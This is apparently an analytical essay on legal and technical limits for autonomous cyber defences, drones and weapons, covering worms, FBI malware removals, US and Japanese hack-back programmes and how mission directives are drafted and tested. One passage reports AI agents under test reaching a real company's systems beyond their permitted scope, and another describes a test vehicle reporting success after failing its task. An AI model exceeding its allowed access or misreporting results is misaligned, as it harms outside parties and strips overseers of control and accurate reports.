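None of the Tallinn Manual's 154 rules is specifically about automatic responses. They must meet the same conditions as any other response, and a state is responsible for what its program does. The International Law Commission's commentary says that a state taking countermeasures acts at its own risk, so an honest mistake about the attacker does not make the response lawful.

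*Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* argues that using autonomous programs in self-defence, countermeasures and pleas of necessity is highly problematic. The programs do not yet seem able to determine whether an operation breaks international law or whether a state is responsible for it, or to adjust a response to what is necessary and proportionate.

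Good accuracy on each point would not solve the problem, because a countermeasure needs all of them to be right at once. Suppose a program judges four things with 95 per cent reliability each: that the attack broke the law, that a state was behind it, that it has the right state, and that the response infringes nobody else's rights. If the errors are independent, all four judgements are right in

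*0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 81 per cent*

of cases. Nearly one response in five would have no legal basis. Ninety-five per cent is also generous, since two of the four judgements are ones on which governments and their lawyers disagree.

This criticism is strong against a program that makes the legal judgement itself, but weaker against one that carries out a judgement people have already made about a particular server. Yamaguchi recommends preparing response plans for a range of scenarios, because little time may pass between detecting an attack and suffering harm. He also sees a legal use for this preparation, since a record of the plans, and of the milder steps officials tried first, would help a state show later that it had no other adequate means. Devitt wants something similar from her contract, but Yamaguchi's plans guide officials rather than replace them.

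### Two worms and the limits they carried

The Welchia worm appeared in August 2003, a week after another worm, Blaster, began infecting Windows computers around the world. Welchia entered vulnerable machines without permission, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Nothing adequately limited how fast it searched for further machines, and its search traffic clogged networks. Reports at the time blamed it for disrupting Air Canada's check-in and the US Navy's intranet. Welchia was programmed to remove itself in 2004, but this time limit was of little use because the harm took only days.

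A slower Welchia might not have disrupted networks, but it would still have altered and restarted strangers' computers without any way of knowing what they were being used for. Even a correct repair can interrupt a computer while it is doing something important. Good intentions did not reduce that risk, and owners whose computers stopped working had no one to contact about it.

The makers of Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in June 2010, were far more careful. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. Stuxnet sabotaged equipment only if it found industrial controllers set up like those that ran Iran's uranium centrifuges. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, roughly two-fifths of them outside Iran, but no one has confirmed physical damage at any other plant.

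The limits on spread worked much less well. A copy of Stuxnet on a USB stick was supposed to infect no more than three computers, but the worm could also spread in ways this limit did not cover. Its makers had set it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012, two years after its discovery. The oil company Chevron later said Stuxnet had reached its network but reported no damage. Chevron and thousands of other owners who were not the intended targets still had to find and remove the weapon.

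Even a perfectly enforced limit of three would not have contained the worm. If each copy infects three new machines, the tenth generation alone contains

*3¹⁰ = 59,049 machines.*

A directive for action on other people's systems should forbid self-copying code altogether, including code that is harmless when it arrives. A limit on each copy doesn't limit the number of copies. That would require a cap on the total, which copies can't enforce if they can't communicate with one another to count it.

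### Removals that a court authorised

American investigators have also changed the contents of other people's computers, but they did this by sending commands to chosen machines and released nothing that could spread. Since December 2016, a federal judge has been able to issue one warrant covering hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, which makes such operations practical.

In April 2021 a court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove back doors that intruders had left on hundreds of American email servers. The FBI already knew where each back door was, and it copied the file as evidence before deleting it. It did not repair the flaw that had let the intruders in or look for other malware. This narrow scope kept the agents out of the owners' mail, but intruders could return until the owners repaired the servers. The FBI told the owners only afterwards, directly where it could and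 otherwise through their internet providers. An earlier notice might have reached the intruders too.

The operation against the KV Botnet had tighter technical safeguards, which Yamaguchi describes from the FBI's warrant application. The FBI acted only on infected routers in the United States. It tested its commands on the relevant Cisco and Netgear models to check that they would not affect other files. It requested 14 days to carry out the work and 60 days of secrecy. A further command kept the routers from contacting the attackers again. Owners could undo this command by restarting the router, but that also removed the protection, so making such a measure both reversible and lasting requires the owner's help.

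On 14 January 2025 the US Justice Department announced a larger removal, in which the FBI had deleted a version of the spying program PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. French police and the French security company Sekoia had found that they could send infected machines a command, already built into PlugX, that made the program delete itself. The FBI tested the command and reported that it did not affect the machines' legitimate functions or collect their contents. Agents worked under nine warrants, the first issued in August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025. Sekoia avoided the dispute over sovereignty by letting other governments decide whether to have the command sent to machines on their own territory.

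Testing matters more as the number of machines grows. A command that breaks one computer in 1,000 would have broken about four of the 4,258, and the FBI could not have known beforehand whether one of them was in a hospital. Accounts of these removals come mostly from the agency that carried them out, so they are better evidence of the limits it set than of whether every machine kept working.

In all three removals, people identified the malware, chose the machines and persuaded a judge before programs sent the commands, so none was autonomous. The removals do show that action on other people's systems can have a fixed scope, a tested effect and an end date.

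### Who may approve such action in the United States

An American company may not break into an attacker's computer on its own authority, because the main federal law against hacking makes no exception for victims. The military has separate powers, including a 2018 law that allows the president and the defense secretary to order proportional action abroad against active, systematic campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran.

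On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that opens a third route. Vetted companies will be able, under government control, to enter, disrupt or destroy the systems of foreign criminal groups. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) sets out the terms. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. Each company must deposit at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. A company that finds it has mistakenly hit an American person or system must stop and report it at once.

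The stopping rule mainly protects Americans. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* (2026) adds that a company must stop if an operation exceeds its approved parameters. This protects a clinic in Brazil that shares a server with a criminal group only if those parameters account for such bystanders. The same analysis finds that companies get no immunity from civil claims for collateral damage, which could make them more careful or deter careful companies from taking part. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects executives of companies that could act at scale to avoid such ill-defined risks.

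The programme also covers the targets against which countermeasures are hardest to justify, because it applies only to non-government groups and countermeasures are available only against states. Stanciuc (2026), in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*, notes that it excludes hackers directed by a state. Unless the host country agrees, an operation will need to be justified by due diligence, by necessity or by the view that small intrusions do not infringe sovereignty. American approval does not settle whether an operation is lawful in foreign courts. Many of the planned intrusions remain unlawful around the world, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026). Some groups steal for profit and also work for a government, so officials must settle attribution before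 they know whether the programme applies.

A company needs written approval before it acts, so software that carried out an approved plan against named servers might qualify, but software that detected an attack and chose its own target would not. The memorandum set a deadline of 11 October 2026 for detailed procedures. Four days after that date, the government was still moving to appoint the programme's leaders and had not resolved how to pay or protect the companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*).

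### Who may approve it in Japan

Japan's parliament passed two acts on active cyber defence in May 2025. The power to act against attacking servers, which does not extend to private companies, took effect on 1 October 2026. Police and the Self-Defense Forces may now enter a server when they detect signs of an attack and, for example, delete harmful programs, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Launches Active Cyberdefense Program*.

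The police may act if leaving the attack alone could seriously harm people's lives, bodies or property and the need is urgent. They must normally get an independent committee's approval beforehand, and must notify whoever manages the server. If there is no time to get approval, they may act first, and the committee reviews the action afterwards. They must also consult the foreign minister if the server is abroad.

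The prime minister can deploy the Self-Defense Forces against an especially organised and planned attack from abroad on important systems. The prime minister can do so only if the attack seriously threatens national or public safety, the response needs the military's special skills or information, and the commission that oversees the police requests or agrees to the deployment. The prime minister sets a time limit on the operation, and the forces always act jointly with the police.

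Japan's arrangement for acting on foreign servers resembles a pre-set directive, except that people remain in charge of each action. Under the National Security Council's *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), the council first discusses a policy for the whole campaign, meaning a series of attacks in which the same group uses the same methods or servers. Officials then decide on individual measures within that policy. Ministries are also instructed to coordinate in advance so that measures can follow quickly. Most of the deliberation that Devitt would do early can happen at the campaign stage, while officials can choose a particular server later, using current information.

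Some of the safeguards are still unproven. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* questions how independent and effective the committee will be. The government told parliament that it did not expect its measures to damage a server or stop it from working normally. Yet a senior figure in the administration compared the new power to the ability to strike enemy bases, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). Other governments may believe the comparison. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that officials' new powers to collect and use communications data start only on 23 November 2027, so until then they will lack one source of evidence about attackers.

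### How much speed is worth

The best argument for automatic action outside the defender's own network is that some attacks do most of their harm before officials can approve a response. A flood of traffic can be too large for the victim to filter. A program that destroys data may be set to start on a command from a server abroad, and disabling that server within a minute could save thousands of machines. Officials who insist on approving each step share responsibility for any harm done while they deliberate.

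Defenders can do most of the urgent work inside their own network. Kott and colleagues called for agents that react far faster than people, but they meant them to patrol "the friendly network". A defender can refuse an attacking server's traffic in milliseconds without touching the server. Attackers need time and money to assemble relays and tools, and often reuse them. Officials may therefore have days or weeks to decide whether to act against a server, even if each intrusion through it takes minutes. The operation to remove PlugX malware, for example, lasted for months.

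A fast strike can prevent only the harm that a company's own defences would let through while people decide whether to act. Suppose an attack would cost a company $10,000 an hour, its filters stop 80 per cent of that damage, and officials take five hours to approve action against the source. An immediate strike would then save the company at most $10,000.

*cost of waiting = 5 × $10,000 × 0.20 = $10,000*

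An automatic strike with a 10 per cent chance of disabling an innocent machine is worth the risk only if that mistake would cost less than $100,000 on average. Without the filters, waiting would cost $50,000 and the limit would rise to $500,000. The calculation is biased towards the strike because it assumes that hitting the right machine ends the attack at once, and because it leaves out retaliation, which could cost more than the attack.

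Speed matters most when defences inside the victim's own network are failing and the harm is grave, which is also when necessity might apply. These conditions are rare, so nobody will have much practice in recognising them. It would be better to have an official on call who can approve a prepared plan within minutes than to let a detector trigger it.

### What could be fixed in advance

When an attack comes from someone else's server, the easiest response to automate is a request to those with authority over the machine. A program can send evidence of the attack to the company that hosts the server or to the national response team, and let them act. False reports would waste their time, so the program needs a cap on requests, but it cannot itself shut down a stranger's server by mistake.

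A directive could also cover removing known malware from a fixed list of machines. A court or another competent authority would have to approve the list, and any foreign country with machines on the list would have to consent. Engineers would first test the removal command on each type of machine. The program would then work through the list in small batches, stop if any machine failed to respond normally, and end on a set date. It could run at any hour without further approval, because it would only have to check whether a machine is on the list and whether the malware is still there.

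Disabling a server that directs an attack is a borderline case. Officials could prepare the plan, verify the server and get the host country's agreement in advance. A program would then only have to check that the server is still directing the attack. Because attackers can abandon the server and an innocent customer can start using it, the permission should last only hours and cover only a temporary, reversible interruption. If the server's use has changed, the program should go back to blocking its traffic.

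No directive should let a program choose a new target from its own attribution or decide that a countermeasure or a plea of necessity is lawful. Nor should a directive let a program destroy data, interfere with equipment that could injure people, or enter systems in a country that has not agreed. If a government ever takes such steps, a person who knows the current facts should approve each one. Devitt's example of a cyber offensive triggered by a threat threshold should also require this approval, because a threshold measures how serious an attack is but does not identify who owns the machine being targeted.

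In July 2026 AI agents being tested reached a real company's systems outside their permitted scope, so people must enforce limits from outside the agent as well as tell the agent what they are. The NATO workshop in Prague similarly suggested keeping the lethal parts of weapons physically separate so that even a rogue agent could not reach them. For a cyber program, a separate gateway could hold the list of approved addresses and refuse all other outgoing connections. The agent should have no password that would let it change the list.

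Stopping is also a better safe fallback on other people's systems than inside the defender's own network. If the program stops only its outside actions, the blocks and isolations inside the network stay in force, and the defender can still ask the server's owner for help.

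## Writing, testing, approving and reviewing the directive

Devitt lists nine headings for an ACD and leaves each country to decide what goes under them. The headings suit a mine-rescue robot or a network defence as well as a weapon, if "commander" means whoever is responsible for the mission.

| Heading | What the text has to settle |
|---|---|
| The machine | What it can sense, how far it can go and which parts tend to fail |
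| Operating context | The terrain, weather and surroundings in which its test results hold |
| Missions and parameters | Which tasks it may do, with limits on area, time, target, action and rate |
| Governance | Which laws, policies and rules of engagement apply |
| The commander's goals, values and risk preferences | What the commander will risk to reach the goal, including the machine |
| Responsibility | What the manufacturer answers for, what the commander answers for, and what people near the machine must do |
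| Safety | How people start, handle and stop the machine |
| Damaged machines | Whether anyone will go and fetch it |
| Records | What it must store for review |

The heading on risk preferences is the most debatable. Devitt expects each commander's attitude to risk to change what the machine may do, and gives the example of a small drone worth losing to get pictures of the enemy. That is reasonable when only the drone is at stake, but a fishing crew should not face more danger because the officer on duty is bold. A higher authority should therefore cap the risk to outsiders under the governance heading and let the commander choose any level below the cap.

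The list has no heading for when the permission expires, which rule takes precedence when two conflict, or who may withdraw the directive. Drafters could cover these under parameters and safety, but they are easy to forget, and operators can't supply them later to a machine without a communications link.

### Turning an intention into a rule

"Avoid harm to civilians" fails as a rule for a machine because no sensor detects civilians and the order doesn't specify how much risk is too much or what to do when the risk is too high. It is a sensible order for a sailor, who can recognise a fishing boat and guess where its nets are.

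In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), Brutzman, Davis and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School set a useful standard for such rules. They wanted every constraint to be a question with a definite yes or no answer, such as whether the vehicle is outside a hazardous area. Their own test program checked before each step whether "ethical execution" was possible, but this worked only because a person typed in the answer.

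Suppose an unarmed patrol vessel has to cross a fishing ground at night with no link to its operators. The main danger is that it will run down a small boat. Its radar detects small wooden boats at 250 metres, and from 20 knots it needs 400 metres to stop. If the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, it needs 225 metres from 15 knots. Part of "avoid harm to civilians" then becomes a speed limit of 15 knots, and the drafters can write the rest of the rule around it:

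| Part of the rule | Text |
|---|---|
| Condition | Radar shows an object within 250 metres ahead |
| Permitted action | Stop, then steer around the object at up to 5 knots |
| Prohibition | Do not exceed 15 knots inside the charted fishing ground |
| Priority | This rule overrides the route and the timetable |
| Fallback | If the radar fails, stop, switch on all lights and broadcast a warning |
| Expiry | Permission to be in the fishing ground ends at 05:00, when the fleet sails |

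The directive also needs a latest entry time, because a vessel still among the nets when the directive expires at 05:00 has no good place to go. If the ground is 20 nautical miles wide, crossing it at 15 knots takes 80 minutes. With another hour allowed for stops, the latest entry time is 02:40.

The rewritten rule is also narrower than the original order. It doesn't protect the nets, or a swimmer the radar can't detect. If rain cuts the radar's range to 150 metres, 15 knots is too fast and the limit should be 12. Drafters should list what the rule leaves out and decide whether people can deal with it another way, such as by sending the vessel around the fishing ground.

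Rules that are sound on their own can still conflict. The order to stop for an object ahead could leave the vessel in the path of a tanker. A directive with 12 rules has 66 possible pairs, few enough for the drafters to check what the machine would do if both rules in each pair applied. Ranking prohibitions above permissions does not settle every conflict, because two prohibitions can also conflict. If the machine cannot obey both "do not move towards an object" and "do not remain in the shipping lane", the directive must specify which one it should break.

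A country can also write rules about when a directive may replace supervision. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a scheme by Amoroso and Tamburrini for autonomous weapons. Its if-then rules set the human control a weapon needs based on its mission, where it operates and how it works. One option is "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the weapon to set limits beforehand. A navy might allow this for a ten-minute run against a submarine in closed waters and require supervision for everything else.

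### The man-overboard mission

The Naval Postgraduate School team writes a mission as a series of goals. Each goal ends in success or failure, and the result determines which goal comes next. If the vehicle can't pursue a goal without breaking a constraint, the goal counts as failed. People can therefore test the orders before any vehicle moves by playing the vehicle's part and answering yes or no at each step.

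In one of their example missions, an underwater vehicle searches an area, takes a sample there, searches a second area, meets another vehicle and returns. If the first search fails, the vehicle skips the sample. If it can't get the sample, it returns at once. This mission can run in only 18 ways, so one person could test them all in a day. Brutzman and colleagues also suggest recording a broken constraint as a separate result from an ordinary failure. Counting these results separately would give the mission 87 possible courses if both led to the same next goal. Orders that let the vehicle repeat a goal indefinitely would have an unlimited number of courses, so testing every course works only for missions without loops.

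In one run in the published test log, the vehicle failed to get its sample and returned to base, but the program reported that the mission had succeeded because it counted any return to base as success. That wording would mislead a commander who read only that line into thinking she had a sample.

Brutzman and McGhee (2019), in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, apply the method to a sailor who has fallen from a ship. A drone or small uncrewed boat helps the crew to find him. The goals in this table are theirs, and the other two columns are examples of what a directive could add:

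| Goal | Constraint | Message to people |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The launch area is clear | The crew confirm the launch |
| Go to the sailor's best known position | Stay clear of the ship and other aircraft | "Sailor found" or "starting search" |
| Search and mark his position | Keep enough power to return | Areas searched so far |
| Track him until he is safe | Keep 15 metres from him and his rescuers | Live video and position |
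| Go to the recovery point | Approach only when the crew are ready | "Ready for pickup" |
| *End in success:* halt and prepare for recovery | Motors off before anyone touches it | Full log |
| *End in failure:* halt and switch on a recovery beacon | Keep clear of the rescue | Position and fault |
| *End in an exception:* halt and await orders | Stop waiting after a set time | The problem and the time left |

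Two minutes after the sailor falls, a ship at 15 knots is about 930 metres past him. If someone saw him fall, a drone flying at 15 metres a second can be back there in about a minute. If nobody saw him fall and he was last seen half an hour ago, he could be anywhere along nearly 14 kilometres of the ship's track, which the drone needs 15 minutes to fly over once. In that case, the vehicle should skip the second goal and start searching immediately. An earlier version of the diagram allows for this by letting the crew enter "port", "starboard" or "unknown" at the start. It also includes the question of whether a person or the system itself decides to launch, and has the vehicle report all its search information.

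The exception ending is the weakest part of the plan. A boat can float while it waits for orders, but a drone with ten minutes of power will soon fall into the sea. If the vehicle has the sailor in view when a minor fault occurs, it could lose him by halting. The team's lifeboat-tracking mission handles a similar problem better. If fuel runs low, the vehicle tries to land on the lifeboat, attach itself or drift nearby, and runs a beacon for as long as it has power. Settings chosen beforehand can also take the place of new orders.

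The man-overboard mission is a good example of how to write a directive, but we can learn little from it about machines that are truly alone, because the ship is nearby. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) propose four levels for qualifying uncrewed systems. They use the man-overboard mission for the lowest level, where the vehicle works in close coordination with the commander. The next level covers lifesaving at long distance, and the upper two allow lethal force.

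For the top level, the researchers imagine an enemy who hides transmitters on a hospital ship so that it gives off the signals of an attacking warship. A swarm of drones that reacts immediately attacks the hospital ship, which the researchers call a war crime. In their alternative version, the drones classify the ship and a person has to confirm the counterattack, so the attack never happens. The invented scenario illustrates the purpose of the check, but it isn't evidence of how often a hurried officer would notice such a trick. The team, whose work the arms maker Raytheon funded, still relied on a person for the hardest case.

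In the 2020 method, planners write the orders in a form that both people and machines can read, use logic software to look for contradictions, and then run the orders in simulation. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues point out in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems* that checking the syntax is not enough. The logic check can detect that the orders both permit and forbid entry to the same bay, but not that the bay is in the wrong place on the chart. It can detect a legal contradiction only if someone has encoded the law.

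In the 2013 version, a senior mission specialist approves the readable orders and can then reasonably accept legal accountability for errors in them. Robot specialists translate the orders afterwards, so the mission specialist has not approved the exact text the vehicle will run. The testers should run the translated orders through the same courses as the originals (all 18 for the sampling mission) and compare the results before the vehicle leaves.

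### Rehearsing at a pace people can follow

Devitt's idea of changing the speed of a simulation can mean slowing some events down and speeding others up. Suppose a cyber defence makes 40 decisions in two seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to consider each. The replay then takes 20 minutes, 600 times as long as the event. If an underwater vehicle makes 20 decisions in two weeks, the commander can follow its voyage at the same rate per decision in ten minutes, about 2,000 times faster than it happened.

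Slowing or shortening a rehearsal hides some of the real conditions. After 20 minutes with the slowed replay, the commander may feel she could have stepped in, although nobody could have at the true speed. The shortened voyage omits the long gaps in which the information behind the orders goes out of date. A rehearsal should therefore also include a run at the true speed, and the replay should show how old the machine's information is at each decision.

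Stopping the replay before each decision and asking the commander what the machine will do is a better test than having her watch it, because she could watch it all without understanding the machine. If she is right 19 times out of 20, she probably knows the machine well enough to answer for what it does, but if she is right only 12 times, she needs more training or the rules are too complicated.

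Rehearsals of a directive are realistic only if they include bad information as well as good. Devitt describes an add-on for a military war-gaming program that lets analysts give sensors false bearings and delay or drop messages. In such conditions, subordinates may carry out orders that no longer match what their commander wanted. The add-on needed more development before anyone could validate it, but the principle is useful.

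Devitt also wants planners to show commanders a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. An officer can see from "between 2 and 15 per cent" that nobody knows the risk well, but would not learn this from "8 per cent". She cites research in which training people to handle uncertain information, away from time pressure, helped them decide faster later.

### Legal review and Australia's stages of control

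Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This applies to a new autonomous torpedo but not to a mine-rescue robot or a program that isolates laptops. The review covers the weapon in general and usually takes place long before a mission, so it can't replace approval of a particular directive. The reviewers can state the conditions under which they found the weapon lawful, and the drafters can then copy those conditions into the directive as limits.

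A weapon's legal review can go out of date without anyone noticing. If engineers retrain the recognition software, the navy has a different weapon from the one its lawyers examined. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) think such a change should trigger a new review. They are right about changes that affect how the weapon chooses or attacks a target, but requiring a full review for every small correction could discourage engineers from making them.

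Australia places legal review within a longer system of control, which it described to other states in 2019. Devitt summarises five stages:

1. Law, policy and government direction shape the design.
2. Engineers test the system, lawyers review it and operators train on it.
3. The government and military leaders give strategic guidance, choose the weapons and set their operating parameters.
4. The government approves the deployment.
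5. Commanders decide to use the system under targeting permissions and rules of engagement.

The military can review a use of force afterwards, and it must keep a record of decisions that auditors can follow. People at a later stage of this system can correct a mistake from an earlier one, but a pre-set directive weakens that protection because the fifth stage ends at launch. For a weapon that waits off a port for three weeks, the last human decision comes three weeks before the attack. The people who approve such a weapon need to be stricter, because nobody can correct their mistakes after launch.

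Devitt wants commanders involved from the design stage, because an officer who first sees the machine at stage five can't change its sensors or controls. She also expects militaries to build up a library of earlier directives, so that each new one takes less work. But drafters who reuse a directive could easily copy an assumption from one location to another where it may be wrong. They should mark every number that depends on the location and have somebody recheck it.

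### Whether a person must judge at the moment of attack

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take care to spare civilians, choose lawful targets and refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Lawyers disagree about whether a human must make these judgements and, if so, when.

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argues that the law doesn't require human judgement in targeting. The rules on precautions, in Jensen's view, require an analysis but don't specify who must perform it. He thinks autonomous weapons may in future do this analysis as well as people or better. He also notes that states' views vary so widely that nobody can claim a prohibition already exists.

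In a passage that Jensen quotes, the ICRC says the rules require those who "plan, decide upon and carry out attacks" to make judgements in context. It adds that the design and use of AI systems must enable combatants to make these judgements. The scholar Masahiro Kurosaki replies that the law centres on humans only because of its history, and that lawyers should explore alternatives.

A directive falls between these positions because a person makes the judgement, but makes it early. The ICRC's wording leaves some room for this, since planners judge before an attack. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack that becomes unlawful is harder to satisfy. Armies lawfully use artillery shells, which can't be recalled, so the duty can't require a means of recall in every case. But this reasoning, like the San Remo drafters' view of missiles, applies only to short flights. It covers a torpedo on a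 five-minute run but not a weapon that waits for weeks. If the facts changed during that wait, only an argument like Jensen's could defend the weapon's use.

That argument holds only if the machine can complete the analysis. Comparing civilian harm with military advantage requires estimating how much sinking a particular ship would help the campaign, and a torpedo's sonar can't provide that estimate. For now, a person has to make it beforehand, and it stays valid only while the campaign goes roughly as that person expected.

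Official texts since then favour human judgement but don't specify when it must be exercised. The elements that government experts adopted in September 2026 require human judgement but are not binding. The US policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels" of it. According to Blycha and colleagues, there was no public sign by November that the Pentagon had finished the update due in September.

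### Who answers when the machine obeyed and people were hurt

If a machine breaks its directive, investigators can look for a fault in its design, testing or maintenance. The case is harder when the machine did exactly what the directive allowed. The fault may then lie in the directive, and the signatory is the obvious person to blame.

How much of that blame she deserves depends on what she knew. If the rule was careless given the information available, she and her advisers should answer for it. If someone hid a bad test result from her, that person bears most of the blame. This follows from Devitt's view that an officer with partial information hasn't freely agreed to what happens. If nobody could have foreseen what went wrong, perhaps no individual is at fault, but the state is still responsible for what its forces did and has to investigate.

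The disagreement is mostly about what counts as foreseeable. Devitt adopts an account of moral responsibility under which a person isn't responsible for an outcome she could not have foreseen. Blycha and colleagues rely on court decisions about negligence, under which it is enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. They argue that an organisation can't use an AI agent's unpredictability as an excuse, since everyone knows that such agents may behave unexpectedly. By this reasoning, a navy that uses autonomous torpedoes should expect some mistaken attacks, even if it can't say which ship will be hit. The negligence argument is a good basis for making a ministry pay compensation but a poor one for punishing an officer, because criminal liability usually depends on what the individual knew or intended.

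The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for a complex system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. Devitt calls such a soldier a "cooked apple", in contrast to a bad apple, who knowingly does wrong. The cooked apple has too small a role in the system to understand or change events. A signatory can end up in the same position if engineers have already made the important choices and her superiors expect a signature by the evening.

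Devitt considers whether a team should share responsibility instead. She mentions Australian plans to hold the software maker liable for accidents that happen while a car is driving itself. She rejects this model for war, where she thinks identifiable people must answer for political acts that harm others. She also wants senior commanders to understand the main decision points of every directive below them and accept ultimate responsibility.

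Naming a signatory is a good idea because someone who will have to answer for a document has a reason to read it. The signature should be evidence of who decided, but it shouldn't make that person take all the blame. The directive can protect the signatory by recording what she saw, which advisers disagreed, how long she had to decide and whether she could refuse. If an officer signs 40 directives in an eight-hour day, she has 12 minutes for each, and investigators should ask who gave her that workload as well as why she signed.

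### Records, review and withdrawal

A useful record includes the exact version of the directive and the software, each rule that applied, the readings that triggered it, what the machine did and any actions that the rules blocked. Devitt suggests condensing uneventful periods so that a reader can find the changes and ambiguities. This makes a two-week log usable, provided the machine also keeps the raw data. A torpedo destroys its own log when it hits, so the crew have to save the settings and target data before launch, and then whatever data the torpedo sends back along the wire.

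Reviewers need to ask separately whether the machine followed the directive and whether the directive was right, even after harmless missions. For example, if the patrol vessel crosses the fishing ground 30 times without an accident, its logs may still record that in 6 of 40 encounters the radar first detected a boat at less than 250 metres. The vessel obeyed every rule, but the 15-knot limit is wrong because it was based on detection at 250 metres, and a later encounter could end in an accident. Brutzman and colleagues' separate result for a broken constraint would let reviewers tell at once whether a goal failed for practical reasons or because a limit stopped it.

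Approval should cover one version of the software, in one kind of place, for a fixed period. It should lapse if engineers change the recognition software or if a review finds that an important assumption was false. Anyone responsible for the mission should be able to suspend the directive, but only the authority that approved it should be able to restore it. Since identical machines can share a flaw, a suspension should cover all of them until investigators know the cause. A machine that is already out of contact can't receive notice of a lapse or suspension, so the directive needs its own expiry.

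### A proposal for checking legal rules while the system runs

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would turn a directive into a legal document that also constrains the machine. An organisation first enters each AI system in an independent register and links it to an identified legal person. It then attaches legal instruments that pair ordinary text with rules a computer can test. Before the system acts, a separate component compares the proposed action with those rules, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person, and records the result.

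The section on defence applies this to the mission plan. A planner writes the plan in the usual military format and adds testable rules to the relevant paragraphs. Each rule states a condition, an act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. The officer who approves the plan puts it into legal effect, and the register records that officer as the person who set its scope. This follows Australian defence policy, which requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for every function that uses AI and doesn't let anyone transfer accountability to a technology.

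Blycha and colleagues illustrate the plan with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. It carries four rules on a dedicated chip that checks every manoeuvre, with or without a radio link. Two more rules run on the operators' computers. When the link returns after a break, the drone sends its records for the operators' system to check. If headquarters cancels the mission while the link is down, the drone may continue within the plan's limits until the link returns, when it receives the cancellation and stops.

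This would improve on a paper directive in three ways. The rules the system runs are tied to the text the officer approved, so the translation is less likely to depart from that text. A separate chip, or a gateway for a cyber program, can block an action even if the main software has gone wrong. The scheme also detects when a system's software no longer matches the version lawyers reviewed.

It doesn't make a vague rule testable, however. The chip can check a position or a time with little doubt, but a rule about permitted targets is only as reliable as the sensor that identifies them. Blycha and colleagues claim that under their scheme the commander's judgement applies to each engagement before the system acts. More accurately, the commander's rule applies, since the judgement ended when the officer signed. They also propose that some kinds of attack should need agreement from the separate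 control components of several officers. This is a good safeguard while there is a link, but without one it would normally prevent the attack.

The paper lists the scheme's limits, including drafting, defence use and people who stay outside it. It leaves open how governments would run the register, what the technical specification and the law would look like, and how an attacker might defeat the scheme. It also leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a second paper and calls for empirical tests. Somebody could therefore try the design first on a rescue drone or an office network, but a navy would need much more evidence before relying on it to stop a torpedo.
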